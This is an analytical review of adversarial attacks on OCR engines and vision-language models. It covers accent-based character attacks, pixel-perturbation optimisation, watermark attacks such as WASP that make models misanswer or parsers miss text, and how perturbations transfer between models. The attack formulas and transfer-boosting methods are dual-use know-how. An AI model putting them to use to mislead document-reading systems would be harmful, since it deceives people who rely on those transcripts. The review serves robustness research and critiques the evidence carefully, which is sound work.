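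The vectors were almost identical up to layer 12, with similarities above 0.999, and diverged from layer 16 onwards. By the last layer, similarity had fallen to 0.60 for shuffled words, 0.47 for similar letters and 0.32 for random letters. Attention to a shuffled word was 2.1 times the clean level at layer 4, 0.8 times at layer 12 and 1.9 times at layer 32. For random letters, the late increase was only 13%.

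| Answer | Unaltered | Shuffled | Similar letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as shown | 96.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| Rewritten as the original word | – | 4.9% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Other errors | 3.6% | 25.9% | 31.2% | 23.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but its output sometimes doesn't reflect it, and that the model rewrites an altered word when its vector stays close to the clean word's vector. They sorted the shuffled words into four equal groups by how similar the two vectors were in the last layer. Of the 20 rewritten words, 19 were in the most similar group and one was in the next.

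The correlation is strong, but it partly results from how it was measured. The model prepares the first piece of its answer at the last input token. If it is about to write "problem" for both the clean and the altered page, its vectors at that point should be similar. Similarity in the last layer may therefore reflect an answer already determined in earlier layers.

High similarity doesn't guarantee rewriting either. In the most similar group, the model rewrote 19 of roughly 102 words, or about 19%. The paper gives a rate of 4.66% because it divides those 19 cases by all 409 or so shuffled words.

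The attention results are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because more attention to a word's patches doesn't establish that the model used the information in them. Mondal and Jagtap describe experiments on language models in which researchers drastically changed the attention weights with almost no effect on the output. Among the shuffled words, attention was slightly lower in the group with the most rewriting.

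Short words were rewritten most often. The rate was 8 to 10% for words of four to six letters and 3% for seven-letter words, and none of the 138 longer words were rewritten. Lee and colleagues describe this as a sharp cutoff, but with only 138 words, the true rate could still be about 2%. A simple explanation is that shuffling changes short words less. A four-letter word has only two inner letters, so the only possible change is to swap them.

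Rewriting accounts for only about a sixth of the errors on shuffled words, and for none on random letters. Most of the other errors were near misses, which could come from imprecise information about the image or from a decoder that is bad at writing unfamiliar letter sequences. In a few cases, the model answered with a different word from the page, which Lee and colleagues see as a more extreme form of the same override. But 3.9% of the answers for shuffled words were completely wrong, compared with 2.8% for unaltered ones, so most of these errors may have nothing to do with the alteration, and the model may have missed which word was yellow.

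### Removing the ability to read

An experiment that changes a model's internal vectors can provide stronger evidence than a correlation. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, took photographs containing signs, labels and screens and made copies with the text painted out. They compared a model's vectors for each pair and found the main directions in which the text had changed them. Then they removed those directions while the model answered questions:

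h′ = h − Σ (h · uᵢ) uᵢ

Here h is the original vector and each uᵢ is a direction of length 1. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest effect was at layer 18, where accuracy on questions about the text fell by 69.6 points. Layers 16 to 20 were the most sensitive, and the vectors in the Lee study began to separate in the same range. Baek, Chang and colleagues, in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, identified attention heads that specialise in reading text, and Steinberg and Gal note that these heads also cluster around the middle of the network.

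This suggests another interpretation of the near-identical vectors in the early layers. The encoder may have detected the alteration, but information about the word may not yet have reached the last input token, the only place where Lee and colleagues compared the vectors.

The location varies, however. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest effect was at layer 30 on a broader OCR benchmark and at layer 4 on infographics. In InternVL3.5-4B, the model with the largest losses on FaithC4's English pages, the largest effect for photographs was at layer 2. The probe of Qwen3-VL-4B is therefore a poor guide to where other models might override the image. Steinberg and Gal also tested reading in general, without altering any characters.

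### How much does each error depend on the image?

*Reading or Guessing?* (May 2026) measures the influence of the image on each piece of a transcript. The researchers gave three VLMs their own transcripts of Ancient Greek and Arabic books, token by token, and compared the probability of each token with and without the image:

gain = log p(token | image, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

A gain of zero means the image made no difference, and a gain of 0.69 means it doubled the token's probability. If a decoder produces wrong words without using the image, those words should have a low gain. The table shows median gains for two kinds of error. In the first, the base letter is right but an accent or a variant form is wrong. In the second, a different word in the same script replaces the correct one.

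| Model | Greek, accent or variant | Greek, wrong word | Arabic, accent or variant | Arabic, wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

In Greek, olmOCR-2's wrong words are consistent with guessing, because the image made them only about 20% more likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image made the wrong words about seven times more likely, so those errors depended on the image. Either the information from the image was misleading or the decoder misused it.

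When errors on the same page were compared, the difference was clear for Qwen3-VL-8B (p < 0.001), borderline for olmOCR-2 (p = 0.031), and not significant for Qwen3-VL-2B. In Arabic, wrong words had lower gains in all three models, but this result is only descriptive. Low gain doesn't by itself indicate an error. Correct Greek tokens had median gains of only 0.45 to 1.12, because the preceding text often makes the next token easy to predict.

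The accent errors are the closest evidence here to the problem of added diacritics. Their gains are well above zero, so the image influenced the tokens containing these errors. But a token includes the letter as well as its accent, and the image may have influenced only the choice of letter.

VLMs make more errors in accents, breathing marks and letter variants than pipeline OCR does. In Greek, these made up 37 to 57% of the VLMs' errors, compared with 16 to 17% for Kraken and Tesseract. Multiplying these shares by each system's total error rate gives 56 to 224 such errors per 1,000 words for the VLMs, 18 for Kraken and 42 for Tesseract. In one example from the study, αὑτοῖς ("to themselves") was transcribed as αὐτοῖς ("to them"). The two words differ only in the direction of a small hook, which an encoder could easily blur. The second word is also far more common, so a decoder could equally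 have preferred it.

### Letter shapes and meanings

If an encoder kept only each word's meaning, the decoder could not recover an unusual mark. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) tested how models represent words in images, using pairs of synonyms that look different and pairs of words that look alike but differ in meaning. They measured the representations' intrinsic dimension layer by layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways the vectors vary.

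Wang and Ma found that letter shape and meaning competed in the early layers. Later layers separated meanings better, but mostly because they distinguished the letters better. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the final block. This makes it less likely that an encoder settles a word's meaning early and then discards a mark. It also means that a mark can change the representation simply by changing the word's shape. An accent could lead to a wrong word this way, though Wang and Ma did not test accents.

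To test whether the encoder loses a mark or the decoder overrides it, researchers could put the same mark on the same letter in familiar words and in random strings. The mark should be missing from the transcripts about equally often in both if the encoder loses it, but mainly in familiar words if the decoder overrides it. Random strings are harder to read overall, so the comparison should include only outputs in which all the base letters are correct. Researchers could also train a small classifier to detect the mark from the encoder's output alone. If the classifier detects the mark in words whose transcripts omit it, the encoder did not lose it.

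## How do changes to characters compare with changes to pixels?

The attacks on text described so far change the string, which a renderer then draws as an image. An attacker can instead change the pixels of the rendered image, as in the attacks on photographs.

Accents are easier to deliver than pixel changes. The attacker only has to write the text, so the method works in web forms, emails and other places where someone else's software draws the characters. The accent is part of the string, so it remains when a reader copies the text, changes its font or prints it, although it may be less effective in a new font. A pixel attack is impossible in some of these settings. For example, if a developer uses OCR as a filter, the developer's own program renders the string, so the attacker cannot alter the image.

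Pixel attacks offer far more choices than character attacks. The search for harmful diacritics had 2,920 ways to add one mark to a 40-character sentence, all of them visible to a reader. A greyscale image of that sentence, 768 pixels wide and 48 high, has 36,864 pixels, and an attacker can make each one slightly lighter or darker. Because brightness can change in small steps, it suits a white-box attack better than an accent, which is either present or absent.

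### The attack as an optimisation

Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, give a general form of the pixel attack. Let x be the page image, δ the change to its pixels and f the model. The loss L is low when the model is likely to output the text y*. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

γ · L(f(x + δ), y*)

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 255 for every pixel i

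To make the model output a chosen text, the attacker uses that text as y* and sets γ to 1. To cause any error, the attacker uses the correct text as y* and sets γ to −1, so that minimising the expression makes the correct text less likely. The bound ε is the perturbation budget, measured here in brightness levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Attackers usually solve the problem with projected gradient descent, the method used on photographs.

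A limit on pixel changes and a limit on added marks restrict different things. An accent 6 pixels wide and 4 high turns 24 white pixels black. Each changes by 255 levels, so a limit of 8 levels per pixel rules the accent out. Yet the accent is a small change overall. With black as 0 and white as 1, its L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) is √24, or about 4.9. Changing all 36,864 pixels in the line by 8 levels, which the limit allows, gives a somewhat larger distance of 192 × 8/255, or about 6.0.

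### Early attacks on OCR

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked the neural version of Tesseract. Instead of setting a fixed bound, they added a penalty for changing the image and minimised

c · L(f(x′), t′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where x′ is the altered image, t′ the word they wanted and c a constant that balances the two terms. They rendered 120 words in 16 fonts and tried to make Tesseract output each word's antonym. It did so for 79 to 97% of the words, depending on the font, and for at least 90% in 14 of the fonts. The researchers had picked antonyms with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could get any word at all. Even so, one changed word can reverse a sentence. In an email about US forces in Afghanistan, the page had "increase" and Tesseract's transcript had "decrease".

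These pixel perturbations were fragile. Tesseract uses neighbouring letters as context, so an attacker can't paste an altered word into another document and expect the same error. OCRopus, another OCR system, converts every pixel to black or white before recognition, which erases almost all of the perturbation. An accent is already black on white, so this step would normally leave it intact.

The attack was also difficult to carry out in print. Tesseract read an altered image of "superiority" as "inferiority" even after Song and Shmatikov printed and scanned it, but the image's L2 distance from the original had to be about five times that of a digital example, and it looked much noisier. Tesseract often rejected images with changes that large and returned no text.

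Pixel changes are hard to hide on white paper, where even faint noise can look like dirt. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, therefore restricted the changes to the strokes of a watermark. They tried to make a CTC recogniser misread one character in each of 158 Chinese sentences as a similar-looking character of opposite meaning. Each pixel could change by up to a fifth of the brightness range. The table shows how often the recogniser output exactly the chosen sentence, including after low-quality JPEG compression and after a slight blur.

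| Where pixels could change | No processing | JPEG compression | Slight blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4% | 38.6% | 44.3% |
| Edges of the letters | 87.3% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| Watermark strokes | 60.8% | 46.2% | 47.5% |

The attack succeeded about a third less often when its changes were restricted to a watermark, but it kept three quarters of its success rate under compression, compared with two fifths for the whole-image attack.

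An ordinary, unoptimised watermark made the model misread 37.9% of the sentences, so errors alone are weak evidence that a watermark attack works. How often the model produces the attacker's chosen output is better evidence, because an ordinary watermark would rarely cause that specific error by chance.

### TrOCR and error rates above 100%

*Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, by Lucas Beerens and Desmond Higham (2023), tested white-box pixel attacks against the smallest version of TrOCR on 1,861 images of handwriting. Attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible pushed the average CER above 1, or 100%, with changes too small to notice.

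Controlling the output was harder. For each image, Beerens and Higham picked one token at random and tried to replace it with the token the model ranked tenth for that position, leaving the rest of the output unchanged. The best of three methods succeeded on 25.7% of the images, and the other two on about 8.5%. In a separate example, they made the model read "A robot may not injure a human being" as "A robot may now injure a human being".

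A CER above 1 requires an output longer than the reference. If the reference has N characters and the output has M, each surplus character costs at least one edit, so

CER ≥ (M − N) / N

Any output more than twice as long as the reference has a character error rate (CER) above 1, whatever it contains, because each extra character counts as an error. If a model returns 60 characters for "The problem is old.", which has 19, the CER is at least 41/19, or about 2.2.

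A high CER can therefore mean that the decoder kept writing. In one example from the TrOCR study, a small perturbation turned "Thetans" into "Rhetau" and "are" into "one". A perturbation ten times larger produced coherent English unrelated to the page. After another tenfold increase, which made the perturbation visible, TrOCR wrote part of the alphabet and then repeated "k /". This last output had a lower CER than the previous one, although it was no more usable as a transcript.

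An average CER can also exceed 1 when most lines are partly correct. If nine lines have a CER of 0.5 and a tenth has a CER of 8, the average is 1.25.

The pixel attack hurt TrOCR's performance more than five diacritics did, but it used the model's weights and was tested on handwritten text, while the diacritic search used only the model's outputs and was tested on printed text. The two results therefore don't show which kind of change is more harmful under equal conditions.

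### Choosing the answer to a question

Pintore and colleagues attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models that answer questions about a document directly from its image. They used 1,000 invoices and tried to make each model answer a question with a fixed phrase such as "No Answer". The attack succeeded nearly every time on Pix2Struct with changes of at most 8 levels per pixel, and just under 80% of the time on Donut with changes of at most 32 levels. Answers to other questions about the same invoice mostly stayed correct.

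The researchers also tried changing only the pixels in a small square in the corner of the page, by up to 96 levels. The attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time on Pix2Struct, but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

Unlike the antonyms in the Tesseract study, the target phrases didn't need to resemble the text on the page, so an attacker with access to a model's weights can sometimes get an answer that looks nothing like the text. But when the attack tried to control two answers at once on Donut, its success rate fell almost to zero.

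The attacker also had to know the question in advance and reproduce every step that prepares the image for the model. Pintore and colleagues rounded the pixels to whole brightness levels during the search, and the attack still worked when they saved each image as a file and loaded it into an unmodified copy of the model. Both models were fairly weak on these invoices before the attack, with answer-similarity scores of 51% for Pix2Struct and 41% for Donut.

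### Pixel attacks without the weights

A commercial OCR service may return only a transcript. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tested whether that is enough to attack DeepSeek-OCR. Their method adds a random pattern u to the image, subtracts the same pattern from another copy, and compares the two transcripts. Averaged over several patterns, the estimated gradient is

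g = average of [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h × u

where h sets the strength of the pattern and L measures how close each transcript is to the original. The search then moves the pixels in the direction that should make the transcript worse.

With four patterns per round and twenty rounds, the attack needed at most 181 queries per page. None of the nine completed English pages met the strict success threshold under a bound of 8 levels. To meet it, the new transcript could be no more than 5% similar to the original, so a transcript with a third of its words wrong would have counted as a failure. Attempts to get a chosen text from Chinese pages didn't change the output.

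Both copies can produce the same transcript, either because JPEG compression and rounding erase the pattern or because the pattern is too faint to change any character. The estimated gradient is then zero, so it doesn't show how to change the image. Even when the transcripts differ, 80 random patterns cover very few of the possible changes to an image with millions of pixel values.

The diacritic search also relied on outputs alone and used about twice as many queries, but each test added whole marks. These are more likely than pixel changes to alter the transcript, which gives the search more feedback. This may be why it did better, although the models and success measures also differed.

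Sun and colleagues caused a severe failure on a demonstration page outside the main test. DeepSeek-OCR began repeating itself, and the transcript grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, a character error rate (CER) of at least 2.5 against the original transcript. Even this page narrowly missed the threshold, at 5.7% similarity.

Larger pixel changes can mislead OCR systems even when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. *AIRRI* (2026), a proposal for displaying text that people can read but machines can't, tested such black-box attacks on three OCR systems. When pixels could change by up to 8 brightness levels, the character error rate (CER) on the attacked lines was roughly 4 to 6% for Tesseract and EasyOCR and 19 to 20% for GOT-OCR, a vision-language model. GOT-OCR's higher rate may be due to the test's small crops, because its CER on whole pages was close to zero. When the limit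 rose to 64 levels, a quarter of the brightness range, GOT-OCR's CER on the crops reached 53 to 58%.

### Watermarks that disrupt the encoder

An attacker can mislead a VLM using only the weights of its vision encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, did this with four models whose encoders held 1.6 to 18% of their parameters. They changed each image to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original. With pixel changes limited to about 13 levels, at least 93% of the models' descriptions no longer matched the picture. When they tried to make a model describe another, randomly chosen picture instead, they succeeded only 2 to 41% of the time. The test used photographs and captions, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work on transcripts.

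Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, used a similar approach on documents. Their attack, WASP, starts with a page that has the word "confidential" repeated diagonally across it in pale grey. The strokes cover about 8% of the page. WASP then changes only those strokes:

x′ = clip(w + M × δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ 0.5

Here w is the page with its ordinary watermark, and M is 1 on the strokes and 0 everywhere else. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a stroke pixel can change by up to 0.5. That would be obvious on blank paper but is less noticeable in a watermark that readers can already see.

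WASP chooses δ to make the model's internal vectors for the clean and altered pages less similar, without using the questions that people will later ask about the page. It divides the vectors into groups, such as those for each block of the page, and gives the most weight to groups that still resemble the clean page. Replacing a plain average over all vectors with this weighting raised the success rate from 87.6% to 96.8% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 69.7% to 71.9% on InternVL2.5.

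The main test covered 1,285 pages and 5,349 questions. An alteration counted as successful if a model answered a question correctly on the clean page but failed on the altered one. Another language model judged the answers.

| Change to the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Random noise on the same strokes | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| WASP | 96.8% | 71.9% |

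The random noise was about as strong as WASP's changes, so most of the damage came from the optimisation rather than from the mere presence of noisy strokes.

Han and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to rate whether they could read all the original text. They said yes in 97.9% of ratings for the pages made to attack Qwen2.5-VL and 97.6% for those made to attack InternVL2.5, compared with 98.4% for pages with an ordinary watermark and 99.2% for pages with none. The attack itself therefore made little difference to whether volunteers thought they could read the pages. Having them retype the text, as people did in the diacritic survey, would have revealed any misreadings they hadn't noticed.

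The watermark can mislead a model even when little of it covers the text. When Han and colleagues placed nearly all of it in blank areas, WASP still succeeded 99.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, but only 21.6% on InternVL2.5. With about half of the strokes in text blocks, it succeeded 96.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 64.1% on InternVL2.5. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen2.5-VL relates distant parts of the page to one another, while InternVL2.5 divides the page into tiles and encodes them separately, along with a thumbnail of the whole.

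WASP requires the weights of the model's image-processing parts. It also requires a separate calculation for each page, which takes an average of 17 minutes for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 for InternVL2.5. Some of its watermarks also fooled related models, but resizing the page greatly weakened the attack on Qwen2.5-VL.

### How a watermark makes a parser miss text

Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, which converts pages to structured text in two stages. It first locates blocks of text, tables and formulas on a resized copy of the page and decides how to process each one, a decision called routing. It then crops each block from the page and transcribes it.

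Across the benchmark's 1,651 pages, the normalised edit distance for text, where 0 is a perfect transcript, was 0.06 with an ordinary watermark and 0.84 with WASP. To find out which stage caused the increase, the researchers combined the layout and routing from one version of a page with the image content from another version, for 200 pages.

| Layout and routing from | Content transcribed from | Edit distance |
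|---|---|---|
| Altered page | Altered page | 0.847 |
| Clean page | Altered page | 0.072 |
| Altered page | Clean page | 0.843 |

MinerU2.5 transcribed the altered page almost as well as a clean one when it was given the correct blocks, but it failed even on clean text when given the wrong ones. Its first stage found no blocks on 37 of the 200 pages, and the share of a page's real content inside the blocks fell from 90% to 41% on average.

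The experiment shows that a pixel attack can make a system miss text that it could otherwise read. It doesn't show that the second stage is robust, because the researchers optimised the watermark only against the first. An attack aimed at the crops might damage transcription too. A few accents seem unlikely to hide a whole paragraph from a layout detector, so they should mostly cause errors when the system recognises the words.

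The table compares the two kinds of attack on systems that read images.

| | Changes to characters | Changes to pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the document | The attacker must be able to write or edit the text | The attacker must control the image that the model receives |
| Access to the model | Outputs were enough for the diacritic search, at 352 queries per sentence | The strongest attacks use the weights; with outputs alone, none of nine DeepSeek-OCR pages met the threshold |
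| Visibility | Accents are visible, but people can usually read the words | Changes can be too faint to notice, or larger but inside a visible watermark |
| Control of the output | The diacritic search caused errors but did not aim for a chosen transcript | White-box attacks produced a chosen output for 26% of TrOCR images and nearly all Pix2Struct questions |
| Survival of processing | Accents remain after copying, re-rendering and printing, but may do less harm in another font | Some changes survive saving and compression; conversion to black and white can erase them, and printing requires larger ones |

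## Does a perturbation made for one model fool another?

The strongest pixel attacks need the target model's weights, and even the diacritic search needs hundreds of that model's outputs. An attacker who has neither can prepare a perturbation on a freely available model and hope that it transfers to the target. Transfer also matters to anyone who checks one OCR engine against another, because the check doesn't help if the same altered page fools both.

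### Shared weakness and transfer

The diacritic attack in *When Vision Fails* damaged all five systems, but Boucher, Blessing and colleagues searched for marks separately for each one. Their results show that a few well-chosen marks can do a lot of harm to any of the systems, but not that the same marks harm all of them.

Two OCR systems can both be easy to fool even if a perturbation made for one rarely fools the other. Suppose that, for a given sentence, about 0.65% of all sets of five marks fool each system, and that whether a set fools one is independent of whether it fools the other. An attacker who could test 352 random sets per sentence on either system could fool it on 90% of sentences, but a set found for one system would fool the other less than 1% of the time.

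FaithC4 comes a little closer to a transfer test, because Lee and colleagues gave the same altered pages to 15 systems. But they chose the changes by rule rather than searching for ones that harmed a particular system. Their scores count each system's errors but don't show whether different systems failed on the same words.

A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could save the marked sentences from a search against TrOCR and run them through Tesseract and a few VLMs, along with the unmarked sentences and copies with five random marks. Each new target would need three transcriptions per sentence, compared with 352 for a fresh search. Researchers would also have to choose whether to give each target the text string or the finished image, since a target that renders the string in its own font would produce different pixels.

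### OCR engines

In 2018, Song and Shmatikov altered the pixels of text images so that Tesseract read a word as its antonym, then tried the images on OCRopus, GOCR and an older version of Tesseract. The attack failed on all three. OCRopus erased the perturbation when it converted the images to black and white, while GOCR and the older Tesseract cut each line into single characters before classifying them. The paper gives no rates, so it is unclear whether these engines read the words correctly or made different mistakes.

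Chen and Xu (2020) perturbed 158 Chinese sentences to fool a CTC recogniser, then gave the same sentences to Tesseract. The table lists the rates they reported for how often each system output exactly the sentence they had chosen, and how often the attack counted as causing any error.

| Change to the image | CTC recogniser: chosen sentence | CTC recogniser: any error | Tesseract: chosen sentence | Tesseract: any error |
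|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4% | 93.7% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Edges of the letters | 87.3% | 88.0% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| Watermark strokes | 60.8% | 61.4% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Strokes of an already visible watermark | 55.1% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary watermark | – | 37.9% | – | 17.1% |

Tesseract made errors on far more of the attacked images than on those with an ordinary watermark. Chen and Xu concede that Tesseract may be unable to handle noise, and Song and Shmatikov had already seen it reject images with fairly minor perturbations. Random noise of the same strength would have been a better control than the watermark, because if it caused as many errors, nothing specific to the attack would have transferred.

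The rates for the chosen sentence are also hard to interpret. Three very different patterns each succeeded on 30 or 31 of the 158 sentences. Tesseract may misread the same sentences in the same way whenever the image is noisy, since the attackers had picked replacement characters that look similar to the originals. The paper does not report how often an ordinary watermark produces the chosen sentence, so even 19% may overstate the transfer.

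### Watermarked pages and vision-language models

In October 2026, Han and colleagues tested whether their WASP watermarks fool vision-language models other than the one they were made for. They reused the saved images of 200 pages, with 894 questions, and made no adjustments for the new model. The success rate counts only questions that the new model answered correctly on the clean page.

| Made for | Shown to | Ordinary watermark | WASP | Difference (points) |
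|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | InternVL-2B | 12.1% | 50.1% | +38.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (Mistral) | LLaVA-v1.6 (Vicuna) | 24.2% | 66.3% | +42.1 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-3B | 6.1% | 17.1% | +11.0 |
| Qwen-7B | InternVL-8B | 9.5% | 12.3% | +2.8 |
| InternVL-8B | Qwen-7B | 5.2% | 11.4% | +6.2 |

The last column is the fairest measure because even an ordinary watermark causes some errors. By that measure, WASP transferred well within the InternVL and LLaVA families but only modestly within the Qwen family. Between Qwen and InternVL, it caused about 23 extra wrong answers in one direction and 52 in the other, out of more than 800 questions each time.

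An attack's success on the model it was made for is a poor guide to how well it transfers. On the same 200 pages, WASP's success on InternVL-8B was 62.5 points higher than an ordinary watermark's, and about three fifths of this gain carried over to the smaller InternVL. The gain on Qwen-7B was larger, at 93 points in the main test, but only about an eighth of it carried over to Qwen-3B.

WASP can even fail to transfer to the same model at a different image size. On a subset of 96 pages, it succeeded on 97.6% of questions for Qwen-7B at the original size. When Han and colleagues shrank the pages so that the longer side was at most 1,280 to 1,920 pixels, success fell to between 17% and 25%. The same resizing reduced success less for InternVL-8B, from 72% to between 49% and 67%. For Qwen-7B, optimising the watermark for several sizes at once raised success on the resized pages to between 23%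 and 41%, but lowered it to 86% at the original size.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The low rates between Qwen and InternVL could reflect real differences between the models, or just an attack that nobody designed to transfer. Research on photographs faced the same question in 2021, when Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between ViTs and two kinds of CNN: ordinary ResNets, and BiT models, which are ResNets that developers first trained on a much larger image collection. For a source model A and a target model B, they calculated

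transfer rate = images that B misclassifies after the attack on A / images that both A and B classified correctly before it

The experiment used 1,000 photographs for each pair, and each pixel could change by up to about 16 brightness levels. The table shows some of the results.

| Made for | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16, larger images | BiT-152 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 39.6% | 27.4% | 40.1% |
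| ViT-L/16, larger images | 43.4% | – | 26.3% | 23.2% |
| BiT-50 | 8.4% | 11.8% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

(The paper's text and the caption of its table disagree about which models are the sources. The examples worked through in the text match the caption, which is the reading used here.)

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that perturbations transfer within a family of models but mostly not between families. The ordinary ViTs and the ResNets fit this pattern, with transfer rates of 87% to 91% within each group. The BiT models don't, with rates of only 25% to 28% among them. Perturbations made for ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50 more often, 55.3% of the time. Input size also mattered. Only 43.4% of the perturbations made for the version of ViT-L/16 that takes images 512 pixels wide fooled the version that takes images 224 pixels wide.

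Transfer was also lopsided. Perturbations made for ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 in 44.0% of cases, but those made for ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 in only 23.8%. Shao and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with a single-step attack.

Mahmood and colleagues trained separate copies of the same architecture on each of two datasets of small images. Between 71% and 100% of perturbations made for one copy fooled the other. An attacker who knows a target's architecture and can train a copy may therefore not need the target's weights.

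### Attacks designed to transfer

Later in 2021, two groups showed that ordinary attacks had understated how well perturbations can transfer from ViTs. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, changed how the attacker calculates the gradient. An attention layer multiplies a matrix of attention weights, A, by a matrix of information from the patches, V. Both depend on the image, so a small change to the image changes the output by

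change in AV ≈ A × (change in V) + (change in A) × V

The attack leaves out the second term and treats the attention weights as fixed. Wei and colleagues also changed only a random 130 of the image's 196 patches in each round, and added a term that rewards a larger overall change within the same per-pixel limit. All three steps are meant to keep the perturbation from fitting the source model too closely. The table shows the average success on other models of perturbations made for ViT-B/16.

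| Attack | Other ViTs | Ordinary CNNs | CNNs trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard repeated-step attack | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| With random patches | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| With a larger overall change | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| With fixed attention | 42.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| With all three | 59.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

The standard attack is a weak baseline, however. Adding momentum, an older technique that carries part of each step into the next, gave success rates of 49.1% on ViTs and 35.6% on ordinary CNNs. The three new steps beat that by about 10 points on ViTs and hardly at all on CNNs, but adding them to another existing method raised success on ordinary CNNs from 31.7% to 52.3%.

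Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, attacked all the layers of a ViT at once. Many ViTs have an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches and goes to a classifier after the last layer. The researchers applied that classifier to the class token after every layer and raised the sum of all the resulting errors:

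maximise L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

where Lₖ is the classification error after layer k. The early layers' tokens were useless for classification at first, so the researchers trained a small module for each layer to make them usable. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor.

When perturbations were made for the transformer DeiT-B and tested on the CNN ResNet-152, the method raised a momentum attack's success rate from 44.7% to 70.2%. When the attack also randomly resized and padded the image in each round, the rate rose from 59.1% to 84.9%. Across all the targets, a standard PGD attack from DeiT-B averaged 26% on CNNs and 46% on other transformers. The strongest version averaged 85% and 89%, which cut the gap between the families from about 20 percentage points to about 4, at least for transfer from transformers to CNNs.

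Part of this gain doesn't depend on the trained modules. Without them, the method still raised the momentum attack's success on ResNet-152 to 54.3%, and to 78.4% with resizing and padding. But the method needs a source model with enough class tokens. When Wei and colleagues tried it without the modules on four source models, some with few class tokens or none, it raised success on ordinary CNNs by less than 2 points over the standard attack.

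Mahmood and colleagues optimised one perturbation against two models together. Their attack adds the weighted gradients of a ViT and a BiT model, after multiplying the ViT's gradient by a map of its attention. They tested it on a system that picks one of the two models at random for each photograph. A perturbation made only for the ViT fooled the BiT model 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed on such a system about 63% of the time. The combined attack succeeded 91.8% of the time. That figure is an average over the two models, so at least about 84% of the perturbations must fool both. Perturbations that fool both models therefore need not be rare, even when attacking only one model seldom finds them.

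### When a transfer rate is misleading

Some studies count errors that the target would have made without the attack. Shao and colleagues, for example, report the target's total error rate on attacked images. If a model misclassifies 30% of unaltered photographs and the attack fools it on 20% of the rest, its total error rate is 44%. Counting the errors this way may exaggerate the asymmetry Shao and colleagues found, because some of their CNNs were less accurate than their vision transformers on unaltered photographs. ShuffleNet misclassified 30.6% of them and ViT-L/16 only 20.8%. But the asymmetry must be partly real, since Mahmood and colleagues also found it after excluding such errors.

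Naseer and colleagues count an attack as a success whenever the target's answer changes. They chose photographs that two models had classified correctly, but the other targets may have misclassified some of them, so a change from a wrong answer to the right one could count as a success. Some of their comparison figures also look like copying errors. In one test, two source CNNs have the same success rates, to two decimal places, on three targets.

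The choice of target can matter as much as the measure. Naseer and colleagues' ordinary momentum attack, made on DeiT-B, fooled one transformer, ViT-S, 85% of the time and another, T2T-24, 54% of the time, so testing only one of them would give a very different impression of transfer between transformers. Weak targets also raise the rate. The highest rate in the WASP test was for the Vicuna version of LLaVA, which answered only 513 of the 894 questions correctly on clean pages, while each of the other targets answered at least 763 correctly. An ordinary watermark alone spoiled almost a quarter of those 513 answers.

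Mahmood and colleagues ran three attacks on each pair of models and reported the highest success rate. An attacker who can't test the target wouldn't know which of the three to use, and so should expect a lower one.

### Any error or a chosen one

The WASP transfer tests and the comparisons of ViTs with CNNs were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted. The two OCR studies also tested targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen output. None transferred in the 2018 study, and at most 19.6% did in the 2020 study. Both studies are old and used none of the later methods for raising transfer, so they are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do now. However, their results fit earlier research on image classifiers, cited by Song and Shmatikov, which found targeted attacks much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. The same should hold for text, because a page has countless wrong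 transcripts and the attacker wants only one of them.

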